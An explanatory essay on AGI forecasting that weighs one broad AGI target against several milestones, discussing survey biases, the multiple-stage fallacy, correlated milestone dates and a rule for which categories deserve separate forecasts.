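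Toner grants that a vague definition of AGI is clear enough while AGI is still far off. Suppose the various versions of AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2036. In 1990 they were 38 to 46 years away, so "about 40 years" would have been a decent forecast for any of them. In 2027 they will be one to nine years away, and no single number describes that range well.

### The case for several

Toner thinks AI is now too close to AGI for a term that only gives a vague direction to be useful. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud". Today's best systems are inside it, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a sense that earlier programs weren't.

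In one of her examples, three people discuss AGI. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means AI that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. The average of their forecast dates would not be a forecast for any of these three kinds of AI.

Toner finds that people use "AGI" for two main purposes, one of which is to say that AI still has a long way to go. For that purpose she suggests "superintelligence", which is still far enough from current systems to indicate a direction. That may not last, since one of her readers has already seen the same confusion starting around "superintelligence".

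Others use "AGI" to predict that life will change completely at some point. Toner wants them to name the milestone they think will cause the change, and suggests four:

- fully automated AI R&D, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which could do without people;
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

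Two other researchers care more about the sequence of events than about what to call them. Michael Aird, whom Stein-Perlman quotes, thinks that for some decisions it may be more useful to know when, in what order and how far apart AI will reach various lower levels of ability than to know when transformative AI will arrive. Ashwin Acharya wants forecasters to think about which abilities will emerge over time and how those abilities affect which actions are worth taking.

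A single date for AGI can't show which abilities AI gains first. *Cyborg Periods*, a post about the several transitions that AI might bring, compares futures in which AI automates coordination before it automates AI research with futures in which the order is reversed. If coordination comes first, governments and companies might have better tools for agreeing on limits before the research speeds up. Two futures with the same date for AGI could therefore carry very different risks. The post also considers it unlikely that anyone can predict the order accurately with current knowledge, so forecasters have reason to track which ability arrives first.

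### What each extra category costs

Forecasters have much less evidence about some categories than others. They can use decades of data on chip prices and several years of METR's time-horizon data, but they know almost nothing about how long AI will take to get from the 90th to the 99th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. A forecaster who has to give dates for both levels will probably estimate one and guess the gap to the other, so the second date adds no information.

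More categories also mean more boundaries to argue about. For example, Cotra draws the line for near-full automation at a 25% slowdown from firing an AI company's technical staff, but nothing important happens when that slowdown falls from 26% to 24%.

Long surveys also tire respondents. The AI Impacts surveys collect three pairs of a year and a probability for each event, so a survey about twenty milestones would need sixty pairs. By the fifteenth milestone, a respondent may just add a year to her previous answer, and an analyst could mistake this for a belief about how far apart the milestones are. Asking each person about only a few milestones avoids this problem but can prevent analysts from comparing one person's forecasts for different milestones. In the 2023 survey, no respondent forecast both high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, so analysts can't calculate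 the gap any individual expected between the two.

A long list of dates can also look more precise than the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose she gives one milestone a median of March 2031 and another a median of September 2031, but thinks either could easily arrive any time from 2027 to 2045. A chart of the medians would show a clear sequence, although she has almost no idea which will come first.

Stein-Perlman says a survey should also make clear whether respondents should assume that no catastrophe happens first, whether they should give their own impression or take other people's views into account, whether they should date when the target becomes feasible or when it actually happens, and whether they should assume that safety concerns won't slow progress. These four choices create 2⁴ = 16 versions of every target, or 160 questions for ten targets. It is better to choose one version and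 use it for every target, unless the survey is about the effect of one of these choices, such as a deliberate slowdown.

### How the list of options changes the answers

Splitting an event into parts can also change how likely people say it is. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that *unpacking* an event, or spelling out the ways it could happen, usually leads people to give it a higher probability. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

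One possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint about what the researcher considers likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number can't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Forecasters might react in the same way to a question about AI causing mass unemployment by 2040. They would probably give a higher probability if the question mentioned office software, self-driving trucks and factory robots as possible causes. But the effect depends on which examples the question mentions. In experiments by the psychologist Edward Wisniewski and colleagues, listing untypical examples of an event made people think it was *less* likely. Mentioning an untypical cause, such as robot beekeepers, could therefore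 lower the estimate.

Tversky and Koehler studied events that can happen in any one of several ways, whereas many definitions of AGI require AI to do several things at once. Listing those requirements may draw attention to the hardest one and push the forecast date later. This may have happened to the AI Impacts respondents who thought about surgeons and truck drivers before forecasting full automation of labor. So the research on unpacking doesn't show that splitting AGI into parts makes forecasts too early.

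The set of options affects forecasts even when each option is worded neutrally. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that the probabilities people assign drift toward an equal split among the options they see. They suspect that people start by treating all the options as equally likely and then don't adjust enough. For example, it is natural to start from one half when asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, but from one seventh when asked which day will be hottest.

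To see how much this effect could change an AGI forecast, suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of AGI before 2030. Her answer is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on this belief and 30% on an equal split among the options.

| Options in the survey | Equal split gives "before 2030" | Her answer for "before 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030; later or never | 50% | 29% |
| Before 2030; 2030s; 2040s; 2050s; later or never | 20% | 20% |
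| 2027; 2028; 2029; later or never | 75% | 36.5% |

Her belief is the same in every row, but a survey designer could almost double the answer without meaning to, by dividing the near future into single years.

Fox and Clemen found a smaller bias among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it. AI researchers know their subject, but nobody knows much about AI in the 2050s, so their expertise may not reduce the bias in forecasts that far ahead. A survey could check for the bias by giving randomly chosen groups different lists of options. If the groups gave very different probabilities for "before 2030", the forecast would depend partly on the list.

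### Splitting the target and splitting the path

The splits discussed so far mostly replace one target with several, each of interest in its own right. A forecaster can also keep one target and split the path to it into steps that help her estimate a single date. Cotra did this when she estimated separately how much computation transformative AI would need and when developers could afford it. These estimates were useful for forecasting transformative AI, but no one needed a separate policy for either.

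Some milestones serve both purposes. The automated coder matters to software engineers, and the AI Futures Project also uses it as a step toward later milestones. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends milestones on the path to AGI because they make discussions of timelines more concrete and give early signs of progress. A milestone can be useful in these ways even if nobody would base a decision on it, so a path can reasonably have more divisions than a target.

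Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps. By transformative AGI they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied the probabilities.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the rows above |
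|---|---|
| Developers find algorithms that can learn nearly any human task | 60% |
| AI can learn these tasks quickly enough | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Factories and power plants produce enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| None of five disruptions, such as a war or heavy regulation, prevents it | 38% |
| **All of these** | **0.4%** |

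The last step before the total combines five estimates, each between 70% and 95%. Multiplying them is valid because the chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. But small changes in the estimates have a large effect on the product. Raising each of the top five by a quarter, so that 60% becomes 75% and 16% becomes 20%, triples their product.

People also find it hard to judge the later steps as if the earlier ones had already succeeded. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver's reasoning gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, so after passing four he should have had a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who passes four difficult stages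 is probably stronger than he first seemed, and the later estimates should reflect that. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a low initial forecast might still have been reasonable.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. When a reader objected that cheap AI and mass production of chips would probably go together, they agreed and said that their 46% for chips and power already allowed for it. Their estimate would have been much lower had they not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

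A harder objection is that AI might not need every step. One commenter compared the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average as 1/32, because each number has a one-half chance of being above its own average. The true chance is one half, since a high number can make up for a low one. Better software could likewise make up for expensive chips. The commenter later acknowledged that the estimate of running costs allowed for some of this. Conditional probabilities alone can't solve the problem, because the product leaves out any route to AGI that skips a step.

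Another critic noticed that the list included disruptions that could delay AI but no surprises that could speed it up, such as an international race or a scientific breakthrough made by expensive early AI. Adding three such surprises, each with a 5% chance and each enough to bring about AGI by 2043, would raise the total from 0.4% to about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called it very reasonable to include them. Since adding three unlikely events can raise the estimate more than thirtyfold, it is a poor basis for ruling out AGI by 2043.

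Splitting can also produce the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and adding up their probabilities. Five routes to AGI with a 20% chance each would add up to 100%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 20%.

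### When a second date is redundant

A forecaster who dates two milestones might give little more information than if she had dated one. It depends on how much of her uncertainty the milestones share. She can think of each date as

date of milestone = expected date + shared delay + own delay

The shared delay comes from things that affect both milestones, such as a shortage of chips. The own delay affects only one of them, like a problem with robot hands. Suppose the delays are independent of one another, and the shared delay has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 4 years. If each milestone's own delay has a standard deviation of 1 year, the correlation between the two dates is

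4² ÷ (4² + 1²) = 16/17 ≈ 0.94

If each milestone's own delay has a standard deviation of 4 years instead, the correlation is 16/32, or 0.5. The other figures below follow from the same assumptions. The last row also assumes that the delays follow a bell curve.

| | Own delay of 1 year | Own delay of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the dates | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty about the later milestone at first | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
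| Uncertainty about it once the earlier date is known | 1.4 years | 4.9 years |
| Uncertainty about the gap between them | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| Chance that they arrive in reverse order, if the expected gap is 2 years | 8% | 36% |

With a correlation of 0.94, the forecaster could give one date and say that the other milestone should follow about two years later, and planners would lose very little information. If the correlation is 0.5, knowing the date of one milestone leaves most of the uncertainty about the other, and even their order is in doubt, so planners would learn much more from a second date.

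Forecasters could estimate how much later they would expect the second milestone if the first came four years later than they expect, which is simpler than estimating a correlation directly. In these examples, the answers are 3.8 years for the correlation of 0.94 and 2 years for 0.5.

When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April 2026, its median dates for the automated coder and TED-AI moved together, so someone following only one would have learned nearly everything about the revision. This is partly because the project's model derives one date from the other. Forecasters who doubt that better coding leads to better AI in every other field would expect the two dates to move together much less.

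### A rule for keeping two categories apart

The following rule is this reference's own. Two categories should have separate forecasts if they meet four conditions:

- **Decisions:** people would do something different if one arrived than if the other did.
- **Separation:** they will probably arrive far enough apart for that difference to matter.
- **Recognition:** observers could tell which of them had happened at the time.
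- **Evidence:** learning about one would leave a lot of uncertainty about the other.

Two categories can be well separated even if they have the same median date. In the example with 4 years of own delay, two milestones with the same median would arrive 4.5 years apart on average, but nobody would know in advance which would come first. With 1 year of own delay, the average gap would be about 1.1 years.

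If two categories meet every condition except the one about evidence, a forecaster can keep both names and need only give one date and the expected delay between them. If people would make the same decisions in both cases, the forecaster can drop one category, preferably the one that is harder to check.

Requiring that people can recognize when AI has reached a category rules out more categories than it might seem to. A reader of the AI Futures Project's work argued that the automated coder milestone depends on a choice no company really faces, between firing all its engineers and giving up AI. A company that did either would probably fall behind and fail, so imagining the choice doesn't settle whether AI has reached the milestone. The answer would be obvious only when AI was far past it, and by then a later milestone might have arrived too.

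But a category can be easy to recognize and still not be very useful. Some policymakers would like to define AGI by the computing power used in training, because they could measure it. Sarma and colleagues warn that computing power is only a crude guide to what a system can do, and that a threshold would encourage companies to stay just below it.

Stein-Perlman's criteria for choosing a forecasting target are that it should be useful or track something people care about, and that it should be easy to forecast. He tentatively adds that it should be simple or concrete, and that it should depend only on the AI and not on other facts about the world. These criteria can help decide which of two similar categories to keep. The last one shouldn't decide much else, though, because self-sufficient AI depends on robots and factories, and a forecast of it should tell people about those.

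### Which categories survive

Most of the pairs from earlier sections fail the rule on at least one condition.

| Pair | Different decisions? | Well separated? | Recognizable? | Different evidence? | Keep both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Metaculus's weakly general and general systems | No | By about three years | Mostly | Partly | No |
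| DeepMind's Expert and Exceptional AGI | Hardly | Unknown | No | No | No |
| AI that can do 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks | Yes | Disputed | No | Partly | No |
| Automated coder and superhuman AI researcher | Hardly | Probably not | Barely | Partly | No |
| Automated AI research and nearly all cognitive work | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Nearly all cognitive work and self-sufficient AI | Yes | Probably | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
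| Nearly all cognitive work and economic transformation | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts are rough, and a reader who knows of a decision that depends on the difference between Expert and Exceptional AGI has reason to keep both. Metaculus's rules make its two systems fairly easy to tell apart, and a robot that assembles a model car needs abilities that a chatbot doesn't. The distinction fails only because it is hard to think of anyone who would act differently depending on whether the robot had built the car.

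Four categories are left. The first is *automated AI research*, meaning that AI could carry on the work at a leading AI company about as well without the company's human researchers as with them. Governments that want outside oversight of such a company would need it in place before AI reaches that point. The best evidence comes from inside the companies, for example from experiments that compare AI working alone with people working alone.

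The category *nearly all cognitive work* is close to what many people mean by AGI. To reach it, AI would have to learn an unfamiliar office job about as well as a new employee, which is roughly Toner's milestone of AI as adaptable as people. Schools and professional bodies would then have to reconsider what they train people for. An AI that can run machine learning experiments may not be able to remember months of work with a client, so a forecast for this category needs separate evidence about long-term learning.

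*Self-sufficient AI* must also be able to run mines, factories and robots. This category matters most to people who worry about an AI takeover. Forecasting when it will arrive requires evidence about robots and supply chains, which is where Cotra and Lee disagreed most.

*Economic transformation* could mean a large, lasting change in employment or growth that shows up in official statistics. A labor ministry, for instance, can use a forecast of it to decide when to expand unemployment insurance. It could come before self-sufficient AI, because office automation alone might change the labor market, so the four categories don't have to occur in a fixed order.

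Toner's remaining milestone, conscious AI, would call for different decisions and involve different evidence. However, there is no agreed way to recognize a conscious AI, so no one could check a forecast of when it will arrive. People can still prepare for the possibility, but a survey would do better to ask when most experts, or most of the public, will *believe* that some AI is conscious.

Specific dangers should be forecast separately from AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon while falling short of every definition of AGI. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already require stronger precautions when a model reaches particular dangerous capabilities, whether or not it is general. A security agency should get a separate forecast for each danger it is responsible for.

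The number of useful categories also depends on the forecaster. Someone who expects AI to go from automating its own research to doing nearly all cognitive work within months could give one date and say how soon the second milestone should follow. Someone who expects AI to stall after automating its own research needs to give two dates. A survey of both kinds of forecaster should include both categories and a question about the length of the gap between them.
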